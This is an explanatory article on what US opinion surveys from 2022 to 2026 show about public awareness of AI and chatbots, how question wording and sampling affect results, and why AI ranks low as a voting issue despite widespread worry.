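# Public awareness of AI companies and of how chatbots work: what opinion surveys find

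## What surveys about AI measure and how to read them

Pollsters ask samples of people what they think of artificial intelligence (AI), whether they use it and what they know about it. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research institute, runs one long series of these surveys in the United States. It has repeated some of its questions since December 2022, the month after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. University centres, news organisations and commercial pollsters also run surveys about AI.

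Most of the findings concern salience, recognition or understanding. Salience is how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they decide how to vote. Recognition is whether they know the names of the companies that build AI. Understanding is whether they have a roughly accurate idea of how a chatbot produces an answer. Someone can score high on one of these and low on another. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may vote mainly on AI and still be unable to name a company that makes these tools. A shareholder may be able to name the companies but think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. A programmer who knows that a chatbot builds its reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text may care much more about rent than about AI when choosing a candidate.

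Worry and use are also separate measures. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 44% used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a topline, which is a document listing the exact questions and overall percentages. The 63% figure measures concern, or how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about AI directly. People who are worried about AI may not rank it high among issues, and people who use ChatGPT daily may not know who made it.

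OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after it merged with the rocket company SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Earlier surveys use the old name.

### Questions with a list and questions without

Results can differ by more than twenty percentage points depending on whether a question is open-ended, so that respondents answer in their own words, or closed, with a fixed list of answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) describes a poll Pew conducted after the 2008 presidential election, which asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some respondents heard a list of five issues, and others heard no list. Of those who heard the list, 58% chose the economy, while 35% of the others named it unprompted. Only 8% of those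 who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it.

More people will probably name AI as the most important issue if a survey lists it than if they have to write in an answer, and almost nobody will name it if the survey offers a list without it. The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample of Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew offered the other half "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", 52% chose it. "AI" and "losing jobs to AI" could easily get different results in the same way. People who fill in a survey themselves also tend to choose options near the top of a list, which is why Pew shuffles many of its lists.

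Open-ended questions also have drawbacks. Someone has to sort the answers into categories, and more people skip the question. When Pew asked in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 8% left the box empty, while fewer than 0.5% skipped the closed questions just before and after it.

A closed question about company names measures prompted recognition, which is whether people say they have heard of a name when they see it on a list. An open-ended question measures unprompted recall, which is whether they can produce the name without help. People can easily claim to recognise a name they don't know, so pollsters sometimes check for this by adding a decoy, an invented name, to the list. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a similar Pew test with 11,114 online volunteers. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform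 that does not exist, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such checks. It is presumably even easier to claim to have heard of a name than to claim to have used or done something. If 5% or 6% of volunteers in a survey say they have heard of a small AI company, hardly any of them may really know of it.

### Who answers

Mercer's respondents came from a volunteer, or "opt-in", panel, which recruits through online advertisements, email lists and similar channels, and typically pays a small reward per survey. A probability panel instead recruits by random selection from the population. Pew Research Center recruits its panel this way, according to the methodology of *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew draws a random sample of households from the Postal Service's list of addresses, mails each one a letter and some money, and picks the adult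 with the next birthday, so nobody can join uninvited. For the February 2026 survey, Pew sampled 5,854 members of its panel, and 5,119 of them answered.

Volunteer polls and probability panels can give very different results. In a December 2023 volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". When Pew asked its own panel about the same statement a month later, the figure was 3%, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). The likely cause is people who click through surveys for the reward without reading them. In an earlier volunteer sample, 12% of those who gave their age as under 30 also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew relies on probability panels and so has a stake in this comparison, but the gap is hard to dismiss because both polls used the same wording.

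In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, acknowledges that both kinds of panel may give similar results on a broad question to all adults, such as approval of the president. But the errors are concentrated among young adults and in estimates of rare beliefs and behaviours, so volunteer-panel findings about how young people see AI, or about unusual beliefs concerning chatbots, warrant the most doubt. YouGov, which conducted a May 2026 survey on AI for CBS News (2026), draws its samples from a volunteer panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* explains.

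Even a randomly selected sample can still be unbalanced, because many people don't take part. The response rate for Pew's February survey falls from 87% to 3% when Pew counts people who ignored the first letter or later dropped out of the panel. Pollsters try to correct this imbalance by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one until the sample resembles the population on traits such as age, education and region.

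The Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed Americans about AI twice in 2026, overrepresented college graduates in the first survey of its current panel, in 2024. They made up 51.8% of respondents but only 35.9% of adult citizens. Weighting reduced their share to 37.7%, according to *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024). The average graduate then counted as about 0.7 of a respondent, and the average person whose schooling ended with high school as about 1.7. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster weights on. If people who like technology know more about AI and are more likely to join a panel than others of the same age and schooling, the weighted result will still overstate what the public knows.

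Pollsters also differ in the populations they aim to represent. The May 2026 Marquette Law School Poll (2026) included 1,001 adults, of whom 857 were registered voters and 576 were "likely voters". Marquette counts people as likely voters if they say they are certain to vote in November, but other pollsters use their own definitions. The Annenberg surveys represent adult citizens, while Pew's represent all adults, citizens or not. It is unclear how much these choices affect answers about AI. The effect on voting intentions in 2026 was small. In *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms*, Morris (2026) reports that screening for likely voters shifted congressional polling by a point or two towards the Democrats.

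### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of sampling error puts a size on that luck. At the usual 95% confidence level, if a pollster drew 100 samples in the same way, about 95 of them would land within the margin of the true value. R Documentation's *Calculate the margin of error (including design effect) of a sample* gives the formula, in percentage points, as

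$$\text{margin} = 100 \times z \times \sqrt{\text{deff}} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a proportion, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The remaining term, deff, is the design effect: the precision that a survey loses because its respondents do not all count equally. Su and colleagues compute it from the respondents' weights *w*:

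$$\text{deff} = \frac{n\sum w^2}{\left(\sum w\right)^2}$$

If every respondent has a weight of 1, the design effect is 1 and doesn't change the margin of error. If half the respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5, the design effect is 1.25.

The May edition of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people, conducted between 17 February and 20 March, with a design effect of 1.68. Pollsters publish the margin of error for a share of 50%, where it is widest, so *p* is 0.5. The square root of 0.25/1,329 is 0.0137. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0269, or 2.7 points, the margin without weighting. Multiplying that by 1.296, the square root of 1.68, gives 0.0348, which rounds to the published 3.5 points. Weighting leaves the survey as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people.

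The same formula gives a margin of 2.1 points for an answer that 10% of the sample chose. Subgroups have much larger margins. The margin for the 115 independents in that edition is about 12 points, if their design effect matches that of the whole sample, so a ten-point gap between them and Republicans could be noise.

The difference between two surveys reflects the sampling error in both. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, and the August edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two waves. The share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, but chance could account for the change, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6 points, and chance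 alone is very unlikely to produce a rise that large.

Strictly, none of this arithmetic applies to volunteer panels. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the professional body of American pollsters, states that the margin holds only where each person has a known chance of selection. CBS News and YouGov still published a margin of 2.7 points for their May survey, which is best read as a rough guide. Langer Research warns that some polls also leave out the design effect and so print a margin that is too small. No margin covers the effects of question wording, such as the 23-point gap over the economy in 2008, which came from the presence of a list.

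### What Americans say they have heard about AI

Pew asks, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" The share answering "a lot" has nearly doubled since 2022.

| Pew survey | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

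The rise to 47% is far too large to be sampling error. The last change, from 47% to 48%, is well within sampling error, and Pew had also dropped a sentence explaining what AI is from the 2026 question. Awareness of chatbots grew faster. The share who had heard a lot about "chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" rose 16 points, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, compared with 8 points for AI in general over the same period. The share who had heard nothing at all about these chatbots fell from 28% to 13%.

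Chatbots are also the type of AI that people most often think of first. When Pew asked an open-ended question about the first type of AI that comes to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as examples. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, 6% mentioned generative AI or language models (the programs behind chatbots), and 3% mentioned search engines. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned driverless cars. Technology companies were mentioned by 1%, but Pew had asked for a type of AI, so that figure doesn't measure how many people could name a company.

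Respondents who say they have heard "a lot" about AI are rating their own exposure by their own standards, and nobody checks whether what they heard was true. The headline figure also depends on the answer scale and which answers are combined, so very different figures could describe the same public. In an Annenberg survey that overlapped with Pew's, 27% chose "a great deal", 18% "a lot", 34% "a moderate amount", 18% "a little" and 4% "nothing at all". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 78% had heard at least a moderate amount. Pew could report that 48% had heard a lot or that 96% had heard something.

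Individual answers also change from one survey wave to the next. Among the 1,240 people who answered Annenberg's question in both waves, the correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some had no doubt heard more by July. But the overall share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount barely changed, from 78% to 76%, so much of the individual change is probably people rating themselves differently on different days. The question is therefore poor at separating informed people from uninformed ones, but decent for following a whole population over years. The answers do vary with AI use. In the spring wave, 95% of heavy users said they had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 46% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

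## How high voters rank AI among political issues

AI's salience is how much it matters to voters compared with other issues, which is separate from their opinions about it. A voter may want strict rules for AI companies and still choose between two candidates purely on taxes. AI can also fall in the ranking without anyone changing their mind about it, if prices jump or a war breaks out. Both happened in 2026. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* that voters of both main parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on living costs and on ending the war in Iran.

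In American surveys from 2026, the share of people who pick AI as an important issue ranges from 1% to 35%, mostly because the question formats differ. Only 1% or 2% choose AI when they can pick a single issue, while about a third include it when they can call as many issues important as they like.

AI's rank also depends on how the question is worded. Some pollsters ask for the biggest problem facing the country "today", some ask what Congress should work on, and others ask what matters to the respondent's own vote. Someone who expects AI to take her job in 2030 could leave AI out when asked about today's biggest problem but still want Congress to act on it now.

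### Naming an issue in one's own words

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) directly tested how offering a list of issues affects people's answers. Between 6 and 12 July, Pew asked American adults which one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. One group of 1,793 answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. Another group of 1,761 chose from a list of five issues or wrote in something else.

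| Issue | Own words | List |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not offered |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

The 2% for technology and AI is about 36 people, some of whom may have written about social media or phones. Crime and social issues also got 2% each, while education and the environment got 1% each. More than a quarter of the group named nothing. Among those who answered, technology and AI got just under 3%.

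The list raised healthcare's share from 4% to 19%. Missing answers explain very little of that increase, since healthcare had only about 5% even among people who named an issue. Most of it presumably came from people seeing the word. AI was not on the list, so it could appear only in the write-in answers. Excluding those about Trump, government ethics, Social Security and "all of the above", which Pew counted separately, only 3% of the group wrote in an answer.

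AI did no better in October, when The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" YouGov sorted the answers into 17 categories and "other". Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership with 14% and the economy with 12%. None of the categories was for AI, and "other" totaled 2%, so very few voters can have named AI unless their answers were counted in another category. An answer like "AI taking our jobs" could easily have been counted under the economy.

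AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 1,146 adults between 4 and 8 December 2025 to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Immigration led with 44%, ahead of the economy in general with 22% and healthcare reform with 21%. AI isn't among the ten most common answers in AP-NORC's brief on the survey, *2026* (2025). The tenth, taxes, got 13%, so at most 13% of people named AI. The true share is probably far lower, because the brief reports some subjects that only 3% or 4% of people mentioned but has no figure for AI.

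The same brief also shows how easily a change in wording can move answers from one category to another. Mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17% in a year, while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Most likely, people were still worried about prices but had started using a different phrase. Answers about AI could similarly be split among technology, jobs and data centres (the large buildings full of computers that run AI programs). Many pollsters now use software to sort the answers. AP-NORC used a program called Canvs AI, with a human check, and Napolitan News Service (2026) uses a tool built on Google's Gemini.

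Napolitan News Service, which surveyed 2,000 registered voters in June, reports that economic issues consistently lead whether or not it offers voters a list. The question format mostly affects the ranking of lower issues, including AI.

### Choosing one or two issues from a list

Listing AI as an option has not raised its share several times above 2%, although healthcare's jump in the Pew test suggests that it might. The *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) from the news outlet Puck reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters from 9 to 13 July, almost the same days as Pew's. Asked to pick "the biggest issue facing the country today" from 16 issues in random order, 2% chose AI, 29% the cost of living and 17% political corruption. AI tied with the environment for ninth place, ahead of education, race relations, gun rights, taxes, abortion and drug abuse, at 1% each. The margin of error on a share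 of 2% is about one point, so the order of these small issues means little.

The *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested House districts between 5 and 14 May to choose "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" from 23 options. AI was the choice of 1%, the same share as chose each of housing, education, abortion, taxes and foreign affairs. Inflation and the cost of living led with 16%.

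The length of the lists is the most likely reason AI gained nothing from being included. Healthcare was listed with four other issues in Pew's survey, while AI was listed with 15 in Puck's and 22 in Navigator's, and each of those reminded people of something else. Puck and Navigator also surveyed likely voters, while Pew surveyed all adults. None of these surveys used a five-issue list that included AI, and AI might well do better on one.

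Because asking voters only for their top issue can miss concerns that many of them rank second, Puck also asked for a second choice. Jobs and the economy got 9% of first choices and 14% of second choices. AI got 2% of each, for a combined 4%. In the Navigator survey, including a second choice raised AI from 1% to 2%. These results show no large group of voters who rank AI just behind the cost of living.

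Navigator's results also show that an issue's rank depends on which other options the pollster lists. The share of respondents who chose "threats to democracy" fell from 23% in February 2026 to 12% in May. Between the two polls, Navigator added seven options, including "integrity of elections", which got 5%, and "reining in government overreach", which got 6%. Together, these three options got 23% in May, the same share that "threats to democracy" got alone in February. The simplest explanation is that the same group of voters split among the three options, though Navigator also changed its set of districts, so the match may be partly chance. A pollster could raise AI's rank by dividing the economy into six options, or lower it by listing "jobs lost to AI" and "data centres" as separate issues.

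Some of Navigator's respondents who worry about AI at work may have chosen "jobs and the economy" as the top priority for Congress. Similarly, only 1% chose housing, but 22% counted it among the two biggest costs in their own lives. Many of that 22% probably chose "inflation and the cost of living" with their rent in mind. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff placed AI and data centres among voters' top three issues.

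### Rating each issue separately

When respondents judge each issue separately, they can call AI important without choosing it over other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The economy got 85%, the cost of living 84%, healthcare 69% and the war in Iran 64%. On average, respondents endorsed more than three of these five issues.

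Rating questions typically produce high figures like these. Pew asked 3,917 registered voters between 28 September and 4 October how important various issues were to their vote for Congress. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% called the economy "very important". *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) also gives 73% for the future of democracy, 68% for healthcare, 62% for education, 59% for immigration and 57% for foreign policy. The figure for education contrasts sharply with Pew's July survey, in which 1% named it in their own words and 5% chose it from a list.

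The 35% for AI is modest next to those numbers. Far more people rate education as important than AI, but at least as many put AI first (2% against 1% in Pew's open-ended question, and the same in Puck's list). AI may have fewer people who care about it, but they may care more intensely. The evidence for this is thin, because the ratings come from different pollsters with different wording, and the shares putting each issue first differ by only one point.

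The top answer on Gallup's scale is "extremely important", which fewer people choose. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest among the 11 issues in Gallup's October survey of registered voters. The Chinese financial news site 每经网, in *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), puts the economy and healthcare at 50% each and Iran at 47%. The gap between the economy's 50% in Gallup's survey and its 84% in Pew's is almost certainly due more to the wording of the top answer than to any difference between the two groups of voters.

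Gallup also asked voters to rate the construction of data centres, and 30% called it extremely important to their vote, EconoTimes reports. That is a large share on such a demanding scale for an issue that hardly anyone would have listed a few years earlier. But people can care about a nearby data centre because of their electricity bills or the noise and have no view on chatbots, so the 30% doesn't measure how important AI as a whole is to voters.

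To compare formats, it helps to divide AI's figure by that of the leading issue in the same survey.

| Survey | What respondents did | AI | Leading issue | AI relative to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July | Named one issue | 2%, with technology | 27% | 7% |
| Navigator Research, May | Picked one of 23 | 1% | 16% | 6% |
| Puck, July | Picked one of 16 | 2% | 29% | 7% |
| Navigator Research, May | Picked two of 23 | 2% | 30% | 7% |
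| Puck, July | Picked two of 16 | 4% | 45% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, October, from EconoTimes | Judged each issue | 35% | 85% | 41% |

The first five ratios are rough, since 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding. They are still close together, even though the pollsters, samples and questions differ. AI gets less than a tenth of the leading issue's support whenever people have to choose between issues, and about two-fifths when they don't.

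Some drop is inevitable when people who care about several issues must choose one, but this drop is larger than that alone would produce. If the 35% who counted AI among their most important issues each had five such issues and picked one at random, AI would get 7%. To get the 2% in Puck's survey by random picking, each of them would have to consider all 16 of Puck's issues important. It is much more plausible that most people who call AI important rank something else above it. Headlines reporting that a third of Americans consider AI one of the most important issues and that 2% consider it the most important can both be accurate, but only the 2% figure is of much use in judging which issue would prevail if a voter's views on AI and on another issue favored different choices.

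### Change over time

The best-known claim that AI is rising as a political issue comes from Blue Rose Research, the firm of Democratic pollster David Shor. In spring 2026 it ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, childcare, gas prices and abortion.

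Both halves of the finding fit the other surveys reasonably well. AI ranked above ten of the 39 issues in Blue Rose's survey, and above six of the 16 in Puck's when counting first choices. In Puck's survey, AI was only a point ahead of gun rights and abortion. In Navigator's, it was level with abortion and a point behind climate change, both in first choices alone and in first and second choices combined. Gas prices may have moved back up, as 42% of Navigator's respondents in May counted petrol and transport among their two biggest personal costs.

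The phrase "risen more than any other" could describe a small gain. An issue that starts near the bottom has a lot of room to climb, and the issues there are so close together that a small gain moves it past many of them. In Puck's survey, which had a sample of 1,004, six issues were tied at 1%. Roughly ten or fifteen additional people would move an issue from under 1% to 2%, past all six. Gizmodo gives neither the wording of Blue Rose's question nor AI's rank a year earlier, so the size of the rise is unclear, though it is easier to believe that AI did rise.

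Older surveys also loosely support this direction. Pew asked registered voters a similar open-ended question by telephone seven times between 1998 and 2018. Its categories for those years include drugs, infrastructure and mental health, some with only 1% of answers, but not technology. Any mentions of AI in June 2018 must therefore have been among the 10% of answers marked "other". By July 2026, technology and AI had their own category, tied with crime. Navigator left AI off its list of issues in February 2026 but added it in May. Pollsters offer the issues they expect people to choose, so this at least shows that AI had become a plausible answer. Because AI was new to the list, Navigator has no earlier figure to compare with its 1%.

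The small share of people who name AI as a top issue today is a poor guide to the share in two years. In AP-NORC polls, 2% of Americans in 2020 named abortion or women's rights as one of the most important problems for the government, about the same share as name AI now when a survey allows only one answer. In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The share naming abortion or women's rights had reached 16% by December 2024, then fell to 4% a year later. A single event can evidently make an issue matter to many more people, and the effect can fade just as fast. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since abortion already had decades of organised campaigning behind it and two parties with opposite positions when the ruling came.

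AI has no such party divide yet. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). That was the largest "neither" share among the survey's 12 policy areas, followed by the budget deficit at 33%. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked in October which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues, AI again had the largest share trusting neither, at 49%. Puck's respondents were also less sure about President Trump's record on AI than about his handling of the economy, with 22% unsure whether they approved of the former and 3% unsure about the latter.

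An issue can rank high even when many people answer "neither" on which party handles it better. Reducing corruption had the second-highest "neither" share in the ABC survey, at 41%, yet political corruption was the second most common choice in Puck's list, with 17%. People who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to let it decide their vote, but that doesn't necessarily explain AI's low ranking.

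### The election of 3 November 2026

On election day, about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Any voters who chose AI were among the remaining three in ten or so, along with those who chose healthcare, immigration, foreign policy or another issue.

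Three in ten voters chose democracy, far more than the 10% who chose it from Puck's 16 issues in July or the 6% who named it in The Economist/YouGov's open-ended question in October. Democracy may have become more urgent to people as the vote approached, and those who voted may have cared about it more than those who didn't. A shorter list of issues would also raise its share. In Puck's survey, another 17% chose political corruption, and many of them would probably have chosen the state of democracy if corruption had not been listed. Voters who care most about losing work to AI would presumably choose the economy if AI were not listed.

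## Why many people worry about AI but few make it a priority

In Pew's July 2026 survey, 2% of Americans named technology or AI as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, while 49% said they were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy. Fewer were very concerned about people being unable to find work (44%), and only slightly more were very concerned about the price of electricity (54%) or petrol (56%), according to Daniller and colleagues. But Pew asked different halves of its sample about AI and about the campaign, so the results can't show whether the people who worry most about AI also put it first.

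Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters both how worried they were about AI and how high a priority it was for them. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely but didn't list AI. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

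| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority. About 7% of voters who expected extinction (2 in 27) ranked AI highly, compared with 5% to 6% of other voters (4 in 73).

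The comparison is uncertain because the 2% overlap is the difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be anywhere from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap could be from 1% to 3%. If it is 1%, about 4% of those who expect extinction ranked AI highly, compared with 6% or 7% of everyone else. If it is 3%, the figures are 11% and 3% to 5%. The 7% also has a sampling error of about two points either way, before accounting for weighting. The poll therefore can't show whether expecting extinction raises AI's priority a little, a fair amount or not at all. Even with a 3% overlap, though, almost nine in ten of the people who think extinction likely put two other issues ahead of AI.

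People who don't make AI a priority may still care about it, even though the title says they "don't care". A voter with a sick child and an unpaid electricity bill can be afraid of AI and still find those two problems more urgent.

### What people fear

About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not call extinction likely, though rounding makes that figure very rough. They probably had more ordinary harms in mind. Anthropic (2026) published a long list of such fears in the first results of its survey series, the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov conducted the survey for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025, questioning 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel. Anthropic is an AI company and has a stake in what the public thinks of AI.

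Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher. By that measure, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority, but each of the 20 worried at least a quarter. People cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

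This is a low bar, because people who feel mildly uneasy about job loss once they see it on a list count the same as people who are deeply worried about it. The results also rank fears about AI only against each other, so the top fear may matter little to people compared with rent or healthcare.

Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and in every state. This agreement makes AI's low priority harder to explain, since a worry shared by nearly two-thirds of the public seems like an obvious campaign issue.

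### The harm seems distant

Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI affecting their own lives. He and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs point out that voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which the pair describe as the two industries most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because most of the voters who answered work in neither industry, and factories were replacing workers with machines long before chatbots existed.

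Anthropic's data give better support. The company asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Most people who fear dependence on AI are evidently thinking of other people, or of the future. Similarly, 70% of people who don't use AI at all worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. However, some of this worry does track how exposed people's own jobs are. It was almost ten points more common among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had at most finished high school, and Anthropic notes that postgraduates' work overlaps more with what AI can do.

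Extinction seems far off, which is a good explanation for why it doesn't affect how people vote. Distance explains less well why concern about jobs doesn't either. Pew asked about economic issues "in the country today", and half of Americans were still very concerned about AI's role. Either they already see harm, or they were thinking of future harm despite the question's wording.

### Other problems come first

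Voters had many other worries in 2026. The share very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July, after the war with Iran began. After the election, Navigator asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60% chose inflation and the cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy, 34% healthcare, 33% Social Security and Medicare, 33% corruption and 30% immigration.

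This surely accounts for much of the gap, since people can worry about many things at once but have only one top issue.

AI competes with a long list of issues, though, so an easing of prices alone would probably not bring it near the top. If only a few large problems ranked ahead of it, many more people should pick AI when they can choose several issues, but in Puck's July poll a second choice added only two points. Navigator gave each voter five choices, and the six issues above took 229 of the 500 available per hundred voters. If most voters used all five, more than half of their choices went to other issues.

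### No party owns the issue

A voter who wants something done about AI also has to know which candidate would do it. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Only 9% strongly agreed with the Republicans and 8% with the Democrats, a total of 17%, compared with 47% for abortion, 43% for immigration and 34% for the economy. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar result from an NBC News survey in March, in which 57% of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and neither party had the voters' confidence on the subject.

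Pew's figures don't support the idea that unclear party positions are the main reason for AI's low rank, because issues with clear positions don't rank higher.

| Issue | Agree with neither party | Named as the issue to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 25% | 27% |
| Immigration | 21% | 7% |
| Healthcare | 28% | 4% |
| Crime | 25% | 2% |
| Education | 25% | 1% |
| Environment | 24% | 1% |
| AI | 51% | 2%, with technology |

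The lack of a clear party divide on AI probably affects what voters can do with their worry more than how high they rank it. People find it as easy to pick a side on education as on the economy, yet hardly anyone named education as a priority, while corruption ranks high without a clear party divide. AI's low ranking may also help explain the lack of a divide, since politicians may see little to gain from taking a firm position on an issue that 2% of voters bring up.

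### The answers may mean little

Some people may tick "likely" on a survey question about extinction without having thought about it before. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People who answer this way should rank AI no higher as a priority than anyone else does, which is roughly what The Argument's table shows.

But sincere believers could produce the same table, because they may think that no member of Congress could prevent extinction, or that it is likely but centuries away. If careless or dishonest respondents are about as common here as in the tests with invented platforms and space travel, where 6% to 10% made an absurd claim, they can't account for all of the 27%. The Anthropic survey asked a different question of a different sample, and at least a quarter of respondents worried about AI going rogue. This suggests that a sizeable minority will reliably endorse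 the idea when a pollster raises it.

The 27% most likely combines a small group who firmly expect extinction with a larger group who use "likely" to mean something like "I could see that happening". Pollsters could separate the two by asking when people expect extinction, or by asking the same people again a few months later. Without such checks, the 27% is poor evidence that a quarter of voters hold a belief that ought to dominate their politics.

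### Data centres as a test case

Data centres make it possible to test these explanations because they are the part of AI that people can see in their own neighbourhoods. If voters give AI low priority because it seems distant, those who live near a large data centre should give it higher priority.

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building them across the United States and 14% were opposed. By December, 45% were in favour and 42% were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters that same month, 36% favoured a data centre in their own community, 32% were against and 32% weren't sure, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*. Eleven months later, 76% of voters in the CBS News exit poll opposed one in their community, including 87%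 of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Lundry also tracked 47 local ballot measures on data centres on election day. The side that wanted to restrict them won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

People are more likely to oppose data centres when asked to imagine them closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Actually living near one seems to matter much less. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites an April Pew poll which found that being close to an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views.

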